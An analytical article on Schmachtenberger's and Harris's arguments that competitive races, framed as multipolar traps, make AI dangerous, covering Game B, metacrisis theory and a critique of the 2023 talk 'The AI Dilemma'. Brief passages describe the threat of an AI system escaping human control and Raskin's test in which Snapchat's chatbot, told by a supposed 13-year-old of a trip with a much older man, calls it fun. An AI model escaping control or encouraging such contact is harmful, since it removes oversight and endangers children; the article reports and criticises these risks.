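# Daniel Schmachtenberger and Tristan Harris on multipolar traps and the AI race

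## Multipolar traps and the Game B circle

Daniel Schmachtenberger and Tristan Harris write and speak about technology and global risk. Both argue that artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous largely because competition drives companies and states to build and release AI systems faster than any of them would choose if all could agree to slow down. Schmachtenberger treats this race as one case of a multipolar trap, a situation in which each competitor gains by doing something that leaves them all worse off when they all do it, and no competitor can end the trap alone. The idea also recurs in the discussions of Game B, a loose circle that wants to replace today's competitive social order with a cooperative one.

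Schmachtenberger is a founding member of the Consilience Project, which aims to improve public reasoning and debate. Harris was a design ethicist at Google before he co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that became known for criticising the design of social media. He hosts the Center's podcast with Aza Raskin, a designer and fellow co-founder, and the two gave the 2023 talk "The AI Dilemma".

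Schmachtenberger interviewed Harris for the podcast Collective Insights around 2018, when they had already been talking for a couple of years, according to the transcript in Civilization Emerging's *How Social Media and Ai Hijack Your Brain*. Harris explained that Facebook, YouTube and Twitter compete for a finite supply of human attention, so each has to become more aggressive as the others do. He also said Schmachtenberger had taught him much about what he considered the worst result, the loss of a shared picture of reality. Three years later, Harris interviewed Schmachtenberger for the Center for Humane Technology's podcast. The episode of 25 June, *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021), introduced him as Harris's friend and mentor and presented addiction, disinformation and climate change as possible symptoms of one underlying problem. Later that year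 the two discussed this theme on Joe Rogan's podcast.

### Prisoners, herdsmen and Moloch

The reasoning behind multipolar traps predates the term. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on game theory at the RAND Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play a simple game 100 times. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story that made the game famous, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

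The prisoner's dilemma is defined by the ranking of its four payoffs, T > R > P > S, and the crime in the story is incidental. The temptation of defecting alone (T) beats the reward of joint cooperation (R), which beats the punishment of joint defection (P), which beats the sucker's payoff of cooperating alone (S). Neither player has to be malicious or even know what the other wants.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin described a similar problem with many participants in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), using an example from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. Herdsmen share an open pasture. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it. The extra grazing does about as much damage as he gains, but all the herdsmen share that damage, so he bears only a fraction of it. Every herdsman reasons the same way and adds another animal, until the pasture fails. Pollution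 is a similar problem, except that people add waste to the commons instead of taking grass from it. A factory's share of the harm from its waste is smaller than the cost of cleaning it. Hardin wanted laws or taxes that would make cleaning up the cheaper choice, and he doubted that appeals to conscience would work. His subject was population growth, and he argued that people who heed a plea to have fewer children leave fewer descendants, so over many generations such people become rarer.

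The term "multipolar trap" traces to *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay Scott Alexander posted on his blog Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014. He had been reading *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, alongside a poem by Allen Ginsberg. The essay lists ten multipolar traps, including the prisoner's dilemma, arms races, sweatshops and cancer, and then four milder cases in which bad incentives waste resources without ruining anyone.

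His most exact example is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so together they wipe out their own profits. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If all install one, each farm earns $700. One owner, Steve, switches his filter off and earns $999 while the rest earn $699. Others copy him. Once four hundred filters are off, Steve earns only $600, less than when everyone filtered, and the owners who kept their filters on earn $300. Steve proposes a pact to run the filters. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999, and others start switching off their filters again.

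"Moloch" comes from Ginsberg's *Howl*, which gives the name of an ancient god of child sacrifice to whatever fills the world with prisons, smokestacks and armies. Alexander asked who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. No one does, and he thought that picturing the system as a person made this easier to see. The god's traditional bargain, in which people burn what they love most in exchange for power, also fits. A competitor gives up something valuable for an edge, its rivals have to follow or fail, and they all end up in the same relative position as before, without the thing they gave up. GreaterWrong's *Moloch*, a mirror of the glossary on the discussion site LessWrong, now defines the word in this sense, as a personification of forces that push competitors into choices that leave everyone worse off. The term has since reached technical work on AI. Language Log's *"Moloch's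 bargain"?* traces the title of a paper by El and Zou to Ginsberg and Alexander.

A name this vivid makes cancer, university admissions and the arms race sound like the same problem, but each needs checking separately for whether the participants would be better off if all of them stopped.

Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination through enforced agreements hold the traps in check for now, but that technology threatens all of these. A monarch above the competition might impose order, but he conceded that this risks a Stalin (and real monarchs compete too, against the generals and courtiers who could replace them). In the end he put his hope in a superintelligent machine that shared human values and was strong enough to suppress every rival, whereas Schmachtenberger and Harris see the race to build such machines as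 the trap itself.

### Five labs

In an example with invented numbers, five AI labs each decide whether to rush a system out. A lab that rushes gains 3, but each lab that rushes also lowers every lab's payoff by 1, including its own, perhaps through accidents or lost public trust. If no lab rushes, each ends at 0.

| Other labs that rush | Payoff for rushing | Payoff for holding back |
|---|---|---|
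| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | −2 | −4 |

In every row rushing pays 2 more than holding back. So all five rush, and each ends at −2.

If one lab holds back while the other four rush, its payoff falls from −2 to −4, because it gives up the gain of 3 and avoids only the loss of 1 that its own rushing caused it. Its four rivals each rise from −2 to −1 and keep rushing. An unenforced promise by all five to hold back doesn't solve the problem, since a lab that breaks the promise while the others keep it gets 2 instead of 0. A fine of 3 on rushing would make holding back better by 1, whatever the other labs do. All five would then end at 0 instead of −2, and nobody would pay the fine. A lab that would never hold back alone therefore has good reason to vote for the fine.

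The agreement can be worth having even if it doesn't cover every lab. If four labs bind themselves and the fifth rushes, the four end at −1 each, which is better than the −2 each would get if all five rushed. With only three labs in the agreement, the members just match that −2, and with two they do worse.

Whether the trap exists also depends on the sizes of the gains and losses. If g is the gain from rushing, c is the loss that one lab's rushing causes each lab, and n is the number of labs, then a single lab benefits from rushing when g is greater than c. If all the labs rush, they end up worse off when g is less than n times c. The trap exists only when g is between c and n times c. In this example, g is 3 and the limits are 1 and 5. On Alexander's lake, g is $300 and the limits are $1 and $1,000. If each lab gained 6 from rushing, all five would be better off rushing together. They might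 still harm other people, but they would not be in a trap with one another.

In theory, the labs could also escape the trap without fines. Flood and Dresher's two players did not settle into constant defection, and the mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, described how players can sustain cooperation in a game with no fixed end by cooperating until the other side defects and then defecting for good. Among the five labs, one that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round, so it no longer gains overall when the chance of another round is at least one half. But the labs have to be able to see a breach, and they have to expect another round. A lab that expects to win outright will doubt that there will be one.

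Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander assumes people are wholly selfish, and that assuming they are 95 per cent selfish would already make the outlook much better. How much better depends on how many people are harmed and whether those deciding know about it. Suppose a lab would gain 2 by rushing, its rivals would lose 4 in total, and it gives other people's losses 5 per cent of the weight of its own. It would count the rivals' losses as 0.2, and rush. If a thousand bystanders would also lose 1 each, the lab would count another 50 in harm and hold back.

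### Game B

Game A is the circle's name for the present competitive social order, and Game B is its name for the cooperative one it hopes will follow. Its founders, Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall, tell the story in Denizen's podcast interview *Game B*. Rutt, a technology executive, sold his company in 2000 and went to work at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. Hall, an executive and investor who then went by Jordan Greenhall, joined the institute as a young trustee. After a trustees' meeting in about 2008, they talked for three or four hours and found that they saw the world's troubles in much the same way. They kept talking on and off for several years, and Rutt then put his thinking into a 64-page paper, which he has called a brain dump and which is known in the movement as the Rutt Doc.

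Meetings followed in Staunton, Virginia, and the early group included the evolutionary biologist Bret Weinstein. The members first set up a political party, the Emancipation Party, with a programme close to what younger Americans said they wanted. Younger Americans did not join, which Rutt attributed to their distrust of all parties, and the group gave up electoral politics for the broader project of Game B. The first group then broke up, and its members scattered and took the idea with them, which Denizen's outline of the interview calls going into "spore mode".

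Game B came back largely as talk. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 107* records that Rutt started a podcast, had Hall on repeatedly, and invited Harris twice. Volunteers turned the material into *A Journey to GameB*, an online course that promises to help students leave the rat race. Rutt died on 27 May 2026, according to Rowson's *Howdy on the Other Side*. Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt* notes that he was working on a Game B book until his death.

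The circle's proposals are modest in scale and vague in detail, and the vagueness is partly deliberate. *Game B as Evolutionary Experiment, Not Civilizational Blueprint*, an AI-assisted summary of Rutt's views, describes small communities that try out ways of living and working together and share whatever other communities can repeat. Rutt did not want a finished design because he thought human intelligence was too limited to produce one. He expected institutions to improve through variation and selection, as species do.

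The obvious objection is that a community that pays fair wages, limits its working hours and refuses to exploit its neighbours is still subject to selection, because it has to trade with and live beside people who do none of this. Alexander makes this objection in his essay to anyone who hopes to wall off a garden from outside competition. The gardeners can lose, join the race to the bottom, or devote more and more of their resources to the wall.

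As far as the summary of Rutt shows, the founders answer that Game B should expect most experiments to fail and should need only some to work. Those that work then spread by imitation, without having to defeat anyone. This answer is better than it may sound, because ways of life gain and lose people through attraction as well as through births, which gives an advantage to communities that people like living in. Alexander himself describes the Quiverfull movement, American Christians who calculate that, with eight children per family against everyone else's two, they could grow from 2 per cent of the population to half of it in three generations. But by the movement's own figures, 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults.

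Game theory also gives the answer some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player may also decline to play, for a payoff between those of joint cooperation and joint defection. Defection is then no longer the best move in every case, because declining to play with a defector is better than defecting in return. A Game B community that deals mainly with its own kind is using this option. It works when the harm comes through dealings that one can refuse. It would not help a farm on Alexander's lake, which Mike's waste would still pollute after the farm stopped trading with him, or a village that renounced advanced AI while the labs carried on. Successful communities might in time change the culture around them, but the founders' answer does not show that this would happen quickly enough to affect the AI race.

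Schmachtenberger moves in the Game B circle and shares its diagnosis, though he is not one of its founders. The notes to his early interview with Harris refer listeners to Hall's article "The War on Sensemaking", and he too places competition near the root of the world's major risks. However, he works on a global scale, since nuclear weapons and failing ecosystems affect even people who have opted out. In the 2021 episode with Harris, he called for a new form of global coordination, a "third attractor" that would avoid both chaos and oppression.

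## Schmachtenberger's metacrisis argument and the part AI plays in it

Schmachtenberger wants a third attractor because he thinks ordinary policy, which takes on one danger at a time, cannot work for long. In his view, the world's major risks share underlying causes, and he calls these risks collectively the metacrisis. If governments averted an AI disaster, he argues, the same causes would keep producing engineered pandemics, nuclear arsenals and dying oceans, and eventually one of these would bring civilisation down.

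The word "metacrisis" predates Schmachtenberger's use of it. Jonah Wilberg's *Metacrisis*, a history of the term, traces its present sense to a 2011 paper by David Lane and Dimitri van der Leeuw, who blamed the financial, energy and climate crises on the way society organises innovation. Several writers who adopted the term from 2015 onwards looked for the root cause in culture, education or the loss of religion, while Schmachtenberger emphasised incentives. Wilberg gives the example of an AI company that might adopt a culture of wisdom and careful safety work, then lose its market to a company that had not.

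### Generator functions

Schmachtenberger uses "generator function" to mean an underlying cause that keeps producing new risks. *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, a short text on his website Civilization Emerging, names two and attributes every human-made existential risk to them.

One is win-lose competition multiplied by exponential technology. On the podcast Future Thinkers, he argued more fully that a contest defines winning by a few measures, and the players can damage whatever those measures leave out. People have always fought wars and stripped land this way, but early civilisations could ruin only their own region. Technology that helps make better technology keeps raising the damage each player can do, while the planet stays the same size. He concludes that civilisation cannot survive unless this kind of competition ends.

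The other is the tendency of complicated systems to consume the complex ones they depend on. In his sense, a forest is complex because it organises and repairs itself, while a power grid is merely complicated because someone has to repair it. The built world extracts materials faster than nature renews them and returns waste faster than nature can absorb it, so it grows more fragile while weakening the natural systems it depends on. He thinks a gap in knowledge underlies both generator functions. Science has supplied a good theory of causation, which gives people power, but nobody has an equally good theory of choice, and people use game theory where they should use ethics.

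Schmachtenberger has not kept to two causes. Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors*, an overview of risks, lists win-lose competition, perverse incentives, broken feedback loops and short-term decision-making, and ends with "etc." In 2023 he named a single cause, the pursuit of narrow goals, with growth as its by-product. These accounts look more like different attempts to describe one pattern than additions to the original pair.

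The claim that competition and exponential technology must end in ruin assumes that the capacity to do harm grows faster than the capacity to prevent or repair it. If the first grows by 5 per cent a year and the second by 3 per cent, the capacity for harm will eventually be greater, whatever the starting point. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, Schmachtenberger gives a reason to expect this. Lions and gazelles evolve at similar rates, so neither outruns the other for long, but humans can invent a better weapon within a lifetime, too fast for their prey to adapt. This explains well why people drive animals to extinction, but it applies less well to contests between people, because the defenders can also invent things.

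### From the plough to the AI labs

The fullest statement of how AI fits into the metacrisis is *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023), a conversation of more than three hours from 17 May 2023. It appeared on The Great Simplification, the podcast of Nate Hagens, who left Wall Street to study energy and the economy. Hagens uses "superorganism" to mean a world economy that pursues growth with nobody in charge.

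Schmachtenberger asks the listener to imagine hunters who believe in the spirit of the buffalo. They kill buffalo but protect the calves. Their beliefs forbid ploughing, because they would have to castrate an animal, yoke it and whip it all day. Their neighbours don't share these beliefs, so they plough. This gives them a surplus of food, so they have more children, survive the bad years and end up deciding what happens to the land. Schmachtenberger presents this as a thought experiment and says it never happened in exactly this way. He concludes that a technology that confers an advantage becomes "obligate" for everyone who competes with its users.

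This explains why a bank or an army feels it has to use AI once its rivals do, but it explains less well why anyone builds the next, more powerful system, since no rival is using that system yet.

Schmachtenberger also argues that, over time, the people who worry least about a technology's risks gain the most influence over the rules. A founder who thinks mainly about the opportunity reaches the market first, attracts users and investors, and can spend some of the proceeds on lobbying. A founder who takes the risks seriously spends that money on safety analysis instead, or decides that nobody should build the technology and has nothing to sell. Company law widens the gap because directors have a duty to make a profit for shareholders, while the company pays any fines. He said the people who do worry about the risks run tiny nonprofits that hardly anyone listens to.

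By July 2024 he was demanding that the makers of any technology that might do irreversible, catastrophic harm prove it safe, instead of others having to prove it dangerous (The Great Simplification, 2024). His example was leaded petrol, which the law restricted only after the lead had spread widely. Drug regulators already impose a similar rule, and drug companies still make money, so the advantage companies gain from recklessness depends on the law, and a legislature can reduce it. But the rule would be harder to apply to a general AI system, which has no fixed list of uses to test, than to a drug, which has a stated use that a trial can test.

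A government considering such a rule is also racing other governments. It wants the growth its AI companies bring, because growth pays for armies and alliances, and it fears losing to China if it regulates and China doesn't. Schmachtenberger calls these races layers of multipolar traps. In the example of the five labs, a fine of 3 ended the rush, but here the government that could impose the fine also gains from letting its own labs rush.

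Schmachtenberger uses the labs' history to argue that good intentions do little to prevent a race. OpenAI began as a nonprofit because its founders worried about safety and about DeepMind's lead. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to work more safely, took $300 million from Google, and ended up in much the same race. The people at each lab could justify competing on the grounds that an ethical lab should build advanced AI first.

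However, he was badly wrong about OpenAI's ownership. According to the transcript from The Great Simplification, he described it as a public corporation wholly owned by Microsoft. Microsoft was a major investor but did not own OpenAI, which had no publicly traded shares and whose commercial arm was still controlled by a nonprofit board. The error weakens his explanation, because a public company's duty to maximise profit cannot have drawn OpenAI into the race. The cost of computing can probably explain why it joined, since a lab that needs billions has to offer investors something in return. Even so, the fact that two labs joined the race does not show whether they made it more or less dangerous.

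### AI as an accelerant

AI can help its owner engineer a virus or design a drone, which a nuclear weapon cannot do. It can also help with advertising, finance, propaganda and the chips that run more AI. Schmachtenberger explains this breadth by saying that human intelligence made all the other tools, and AI is that intelligence turned into a tool. Engineers call a technology with civilian and military applications "dual use", but he calls AI "omni use". A system that searches for new medicines can also search for poisons, and one that makes supply chains efficient can find the best place to break them. Anyone who develops AI for a good purpose therefore makes it easier for everyone else to pursue their own purposes.

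He therefore gives AI two roles in the theory. An autonomous system that escaped control and pursued its own goals would be one more risk within the metacrisis. AI used by today's armies, governments and companies is also an "accelerant" of all the risks, even if no system ever escapes control.

His main example is the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led to more use of coal. If a deposit of ore costs slightly too much to mine and AI finds savings that make it profitable, a company will dig it up. When the same thing happens at many other sites, mining does more damage overall, even though each mine is more efficient.

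Efficiency gains can raise total energy use, but they don't always. If AI cuts the energy needed per tonne of metal by 20 per cent, total energy use rises only if output grows by more than 25 per cent. That is plausible where many deposits are just short of profitable, but much less so where buyers already have all the metal they want. Hagens supported the paradox by citing a 36 per cent rise in energy efficiency and a 63 per cent rise in energy use since 1990. Together, these figures imply that output grew to about 2.2 times its 1990 level. At 1990 efficiency, that much output would have raised energy use by about 120 per cent. Efficiency may therefore have saved a great deal of energy, unless it also caused most of the growth, which can't be determined from these figures.

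The accelerant claim as a whole has the same gap. AI also strengthens people who design vaccines, monitor forests or inspect weapons sites. Schmachtenberger knows this, and said that if he had a daughter dying of cancer, talk of slowing AI down would sound cruel to him. So he has to explain why AI would speed up harm more than repair, and his explanation is that markets and military rivalry reward narrow goals and let the harm fall on others. If he is right about those incentives, AI makes them worse, but the breadth of AI's uses does not by itself show that he is right.

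This leads to his most radical conclusion, that groups with narrow goals cannot safely build increasingly general AI. A powerful optimiser told to raise GDP can do so through war and addiction. If it must also account for inequality, carbon and a hundred other measures, it can still wreck whatever the list omits. Noticing that the list is incomplete takes what he calls wisdom, which he distinguishes from intelligence, the ability to achieve goals. A safe builder would need to aim at "the thriving of all life in perpetuity", which no company or state does.

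Schmachtenberger is right that any list of measures leaves something out. But airlines have the narrow goal of profit, and they fly safely because regulators, insurers and passengers punish crashes. A builder's motives matter less where others can inspect the product and stop its use. A group devoted to all life could also make a fatal technical mistake, and he claimed only that it might succeed and would lack a perverse incentive. His argument therefore supports a more modest conclusion, that companies and states with narrow goals should not build general AI without outside restraint.

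### The Sabbath and the third attractor

Schmachtenberger takes his model of restraint from the Sabbath. Without a day of rest, some people work seven days a week and get ahead, then everyone else has to do the same or fall behind, and soon nobody sees their children. A law that stops everyone on the same day removes the advantage and gives people time to ask which goals are worth having. He attributed the death penalty for breaking the Sabbath, and a list of 27 or 29 violations, to Leviticus, but the penalty is in Exodus, and the traditional list of 39 kinds of forbidden work is rabbinic. The harshness is part of his point, since a penalty that everyone expects to be enforced rarely has to be carried out.

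The Sabbath held because neighbours could see who was working and the community could punish anyone who did. A state can protect its national forests in a similar way because it has more force than any logging company. No such force stands above states, and a government that stops developing a technology has to know that its rivals have not carried on in secret. Mutually assured destruction partly solved this problem for nuclear weapons, because each side could see that a first strike would also destroy the attacker. Some leaders, however, still expect the winner of an AI race to come out ahead.

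An authority strong enough to enforce such agreements everywhere would also be dangerous, because nothing would check its power and its corruption or capture would affect everyone. Schmachtenberger calls that future dystopia, even if a central AI runs the economy and accounts perfectly for every externality. The third attractor would coordinate the world well enough to prevent the catastrophe that multipolar traps push competing groups towards, while keeping checks and balances. He expects computing to support it much as the printing press supported democracy, and thinks nobody designing a democracy from scratch today would build the 1776 version.

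When Rutt interviewed Schmachtenberger, he proposed a less drastic alternative, which was to get money out of politics and charge companies for their externalities. Schmachtenberger replied that this was formally impossible. He had already argued that those who profit from a harm gain the power to bend the law meant to prevent it. Yet in his own example of leaded petrol, lawmakers did eventually act against a profitable product. The example shows that reform is slow, which may be bad enough with AI, but claiming that reform is slow requires different evidence from claiming that it is impossible.

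"Attractor" is also a generous word for the third outcome he describes. In dynamical systems, an attractor is a state towards which a system moves by itself, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Competition pulls towards catastrophe, and the fear of catastrophe pulls towards central control. He has shown why people should want a third outcome, but not what would pull them towards it. In 2023 he admitted that the present course "doesn't look good".

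### Do the risks share a cause?

Nuclear war, climate change and dangerous AI all involve competition and powerful technology, but so do useful things such as vaccines and bicycles. These shared features are a shared cause only if removing them would remove the risks, and for some risks it would not. Chemists introduced CFCs as safe refrigerants, and decades passed before anyone discovered that they destroy ozone. They could have made the same mistake in a world without rivalry. *Critical Factors* itself includes volcanoes, solar storms and asteroids among the risks, and attributes only "almost" all catastrophic risks to the generator functions.

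Other theorists trace much the same crises to different causes. In Wilberg's history, the theologian John Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst blame liberalism, the philosopher of education Zak Stein blames the way culture passes between generations, and Hagens points to fossil energy. Within a single conversation, Schmachtenberger first blamed narrow goals, then followed the physicist David Bohm in naming a deeper cause, a consciousness that perceives parts instead of wholes. Because so many explanations fit the same crises, a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them.

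A different argument for treating the cause appears in *the root cause*, a fictional dialogue on the Effective Altruism Forum. Diego, who works on AI safety, tells his manager Amina that if humanity keeps rolling the dice, it must eventually lose, however well it handles each danger. This is true if the odds never improve. At a constant 1 per cent risk of extinction a year, the chance of surviving a century is 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is less than 1 in 20,000. But if the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every fifty years, the chance of surviving forever is also about 37 per cent. Ordinary policy might reduce the risk this way, one danger at a time, without changing any generator function.

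Diego adds that every past civilisation has destroyed itself. One reader replied that his examples, such as the Mongols and the Ottomans, were states and dynasties that human rivals or rebels replaced. Another, Thom, found no proof that present culture is too immature to manage its power, and pointed out that coordination has worked when it was critical, on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and CFCs.

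A defender can reply that those were the easy cases. Industry found substitutes for CFCs, and chemical weapons seldom decide wars. That may well be right, but then defenders have to specify in advance which cases are hard. If they count every disaster as confirmation and every successful treaty as only a delay, no evidence could count against the theory. They could make it testable by claiming only that agreements fail when cheating brings a large advantage, no substitute exists and breaches are hard to detect. One lasting agreement under those conditions would be strong evidence against this narrower version, and AI may meet the conditions.

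The theory is less useful for deciding what to do. Diego scores the metacrisis 10 out of 10 for scale and 9 for neglect, but only 2 for tractability. Amina replies that AI with general human abilities may be only a few years away, and that a patient having a heart attack needs a defibrillator, not a low-fat diet. Diego answers that such AI may take longer, that culture can change fast, and that AI could speed up the change. One commenter, who had urged LessWrong in 2021 to take an interest in these circles, sided with Amina. Another thought five problems were less likely to have a single solution than several specialised ones. Clean water is one counterexample, since it reduced cholera, typhoid and dysentery together. But engineers knew which pipes to lay, while the metacrisis movement, by Diego's account, is still trying to clarify the problem.

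In 2025 Wilberg argued, more practically, that metacrisis theory can help people who work on AI governance choose their priorities. He conceded that the theory seldom deals with policy proposals in detail, and said its validity still needed investigation. He wanted more attention to how one disaster sets off another, and to the possibility that industrial civilisation as a whole is a system misaligned with human values. Of the two bad futures, AI governance has concentrated on the uncoordinated one, in which labs and states race. Wilberg's most useful point is that it should give equal attention to the authoritarian one.

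This can be used to test actual proposals. An international agency that licensed large AI systems and monitored the computers that train them might stop a race. Anyone applying Wilberg's framework would also ask who could dismiss the agency's directors, who could inspect its records, and what would happen if one government captured it. Those questions are worth asking even if the metacrisis has no single root.

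## The 2023 talk "The AI Dilemma" and how its claims have held up

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave "The AI Dilemma" on 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. They spoke in San Francisco to a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers, according to Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). The notes to the podcast version of 24 March, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), mention further showings in New York and Washington.

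Raskin explained his and Harris's approach with a term borrowed from Schmachtenberger, "generator functions". He said that anyone who tackles addiction, disinformation and mental health separately is playing whack-a-mole and never gets to the generator functions. Schmachtenberger goes back to the plough, but Harris and Raskin rely mostly on a single comparison between AI and social media.

They built the talk on three rules, according to the transcript on The Singju Post: a new technology creates new responsibilities; if it confers power, it starts a race; and if the competitors don't coordinate, the race ends in tragedy. Raskin illustrated the first rule with privacy. He said nobody needed a legal right to it until mass-produced cameras came onto the market, and the jurist Louis Brandeis then had to invent one almost from scratch. The other two rules describe a multipolar trap, since no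 single player can stop.

The rule that a race without coordination ends in tragedy is hard to test. Harris's example of success is nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have them, and governments agreed to restrict testing. Coordination may have prevented the tragedy, or the race may not be over yet.

### From feeds to chatbots

Harris called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI. When someone scrolls through TikTok, a program predicts which video will keep them scrolling. Engineers designed such programs to maximise engagement, which seemed innocent. But the companies' race for attention became what Harris calls a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". He listed the unintended results as addiction, polarisation, shortened attention spans, fake news, the sexualisation of children and the breakdown of democracy.

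By the time people objected to social media, too much else depended on it. A teenager without a Snapchat or Instagram account was socially excluded, journalists needed Twitter to promote their work, and politicians campaigned on the platforms. Harris calls this entanglement and thinks it explains why the problem remains unsolved.

"Second contact" is with generative AI, which creates text, images and voices instead of choosing among things people have made. Harris granted that its benefits, like those of social media, are real. But he saw companies racing to deploy it, and he and Raskin expected the race for attention to become a race to intimacy, in which companies compete to make their chatbot the user's closest relationship. The comparison also offers hope, because in March 2023 AI was not yet entangled with everything and people could still decide how to release it.

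As evidence of haste, Harris said that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook took four and a half years and Instagram two and a half. Microsoft was putting its chatbot into the Windows 11 taskbar. Harris also said that thirty people were making AI systems more capable for every one working on AI safety.

Snapchat had just added a chatbot, which stayed at the top of a user's list of friends. Raskin tested it by posing as a 13-year-old girl who had met a man 18 years older and was about to go away with him, out of state, for her birthday. The chatbot said it sounded like fun. When she mentioned having sex for the first time, it told her to wait until she was ready and to practise safe sex, then suggested candles or music. (The trip was for her 13th birthday, so the girl in the story was still 12.)

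The Snapchat exchange is much better evidence than the user counts. Facebook began at one university and opened to the public gradually, whereas anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT on its first day. Fast adoption shows that people wanted the product, but it doesn't show how well the company tested it. The exchange shows a company offering teenagers a chatbot that could not yet handle an obvious case of grooming.

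Harris and Raskin asked for slower public release of large language models, but said that research should continue. Makers would have to show that a system was safe, as they do with drugs and aircraft. Raskin also passed on a proposal that companies check who gets access to a model, since Facebook had recently released one to researchers and someone had leaked it within days. Another proposal he passed on would make companies liable for damage their models cause, as a parent pays for what a child breaks in a supermarket. The speakers also wanted a televised discussion among lab heads and safety experts, modelled on the one that followed *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched.

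Like the fine in the five-lab example, liability would make the lab that rushes pay for more of the harm. But it works only when a court can trace the harm to a particular model, and a gradual loss of trust is hard to trace to anyone.

### Where the comparison is weak

The speakers treated social media's harms as settled, but researchers still dispute many of them. Unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more, and polarisation has other causes, such as partisan television. If the platforms did less damage than Harris believes, the claim that "humanity lost" is a poor basis for predicting what AI will do.

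The business models differ too. A social media company shows more adverts the longer people stay. A chatbot company that sells subscriptions earns the same however long a customer talks, and longer conversations use more computing. It still wants customers to renew, though, and a chatbot company that sells adverts again has an incentive to keep people on longer. So the race for attention may carry over to chatbots, depending on how each company makes its money.

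A deeper problem is that most of the dangers Harris listed for second contact don't come from a race for attention. They include automated cyberattacks, blackmail and scams, which people might carry out with a capable tool. Harris said the new systems were not "optimizing for anything particularly". Better incentives at a chatbot company would not stop a criminal from cloning a child's voice, though a slower release might give banks time to stop using voices to verify customers' identities.

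### Half of AI researchers

The most memorable claim was that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10 per cent chance that humans will go extinct because they cannot control AI. Harris asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half its engineers thought it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing and killing everyone on board.

The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group. The group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17 per cent) replied. Only a random subset were asked about losing control. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) later reported that this question received 162 answers, with a median of 10 per cent. "Half of AI researchers" was therefore about 81 people. The question also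 covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which people could survive.

A larger follow-up gave the same result, so the small number of respondents matters less than it seems to. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues heard from 2,778 researchers at six venues, 15 per cent of those they contacted. Of these, 661 answered the question about control, and their median answer was again 10 per cent.

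The wording of the question matters more. In both years other respondents were asked a broader question, about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and their median was 5 per cent. It should have been at least as high as the 10 per cent for the narrower question, since the broader one includes every case in which people lose control. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the gap might be noise, or that a more specific story might sound more likely. Noise is a poor explanation for the 2023 gap, given 661 and 1,321 answers to the two questions. Harris and Raskin quoted the version with the higher median. Depending on the wording, 41 to 51 per cent of respondents in 2023 put the chance at 10 per cent or more, so "four or five in ten" would have been fairer than "half".

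Critics have also questioned who answers the surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that AI ethics conferences count as venues too, and suspected that junior researchers and people keen to be heard reply more often. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of very advanced AI gave the same 5 per cent median as everyone else. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the result came from worried people choosing to reply.

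The number may still be a poor forecast. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting, and they cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The plane comparison fails here because aircraft engineers have test flights and crash records, while AI researchers were guessing about machines that did not exist. Prominent people still make similar guesses. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and Geoffrey Hinton, who has estimated 10 to 20 per cent.

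The statistic also doesn't fit well with the rest of the talk. Harris and Raskin said they had not come to discuss the "AGI apocalypse", in which an AI smarter than humans escapes control, but much of the question behind the statistic was about that scenario. If it is the main danger, slowing public release while research continues removes only part of it, because a lab could lose control of a system it had never released.

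### Persuasion

Raskin's prediction about persuasion was more precise and has held up better. DeepMind's program for the board game Go, AlphaGo, became stronger than any human by playing against itself. Raskin imagined an "AlphaPersuade" in which two AIs each get a secret topic and try to make the other say positive things about it. He said that with enough practice, it would become better at persuasion than any known human.

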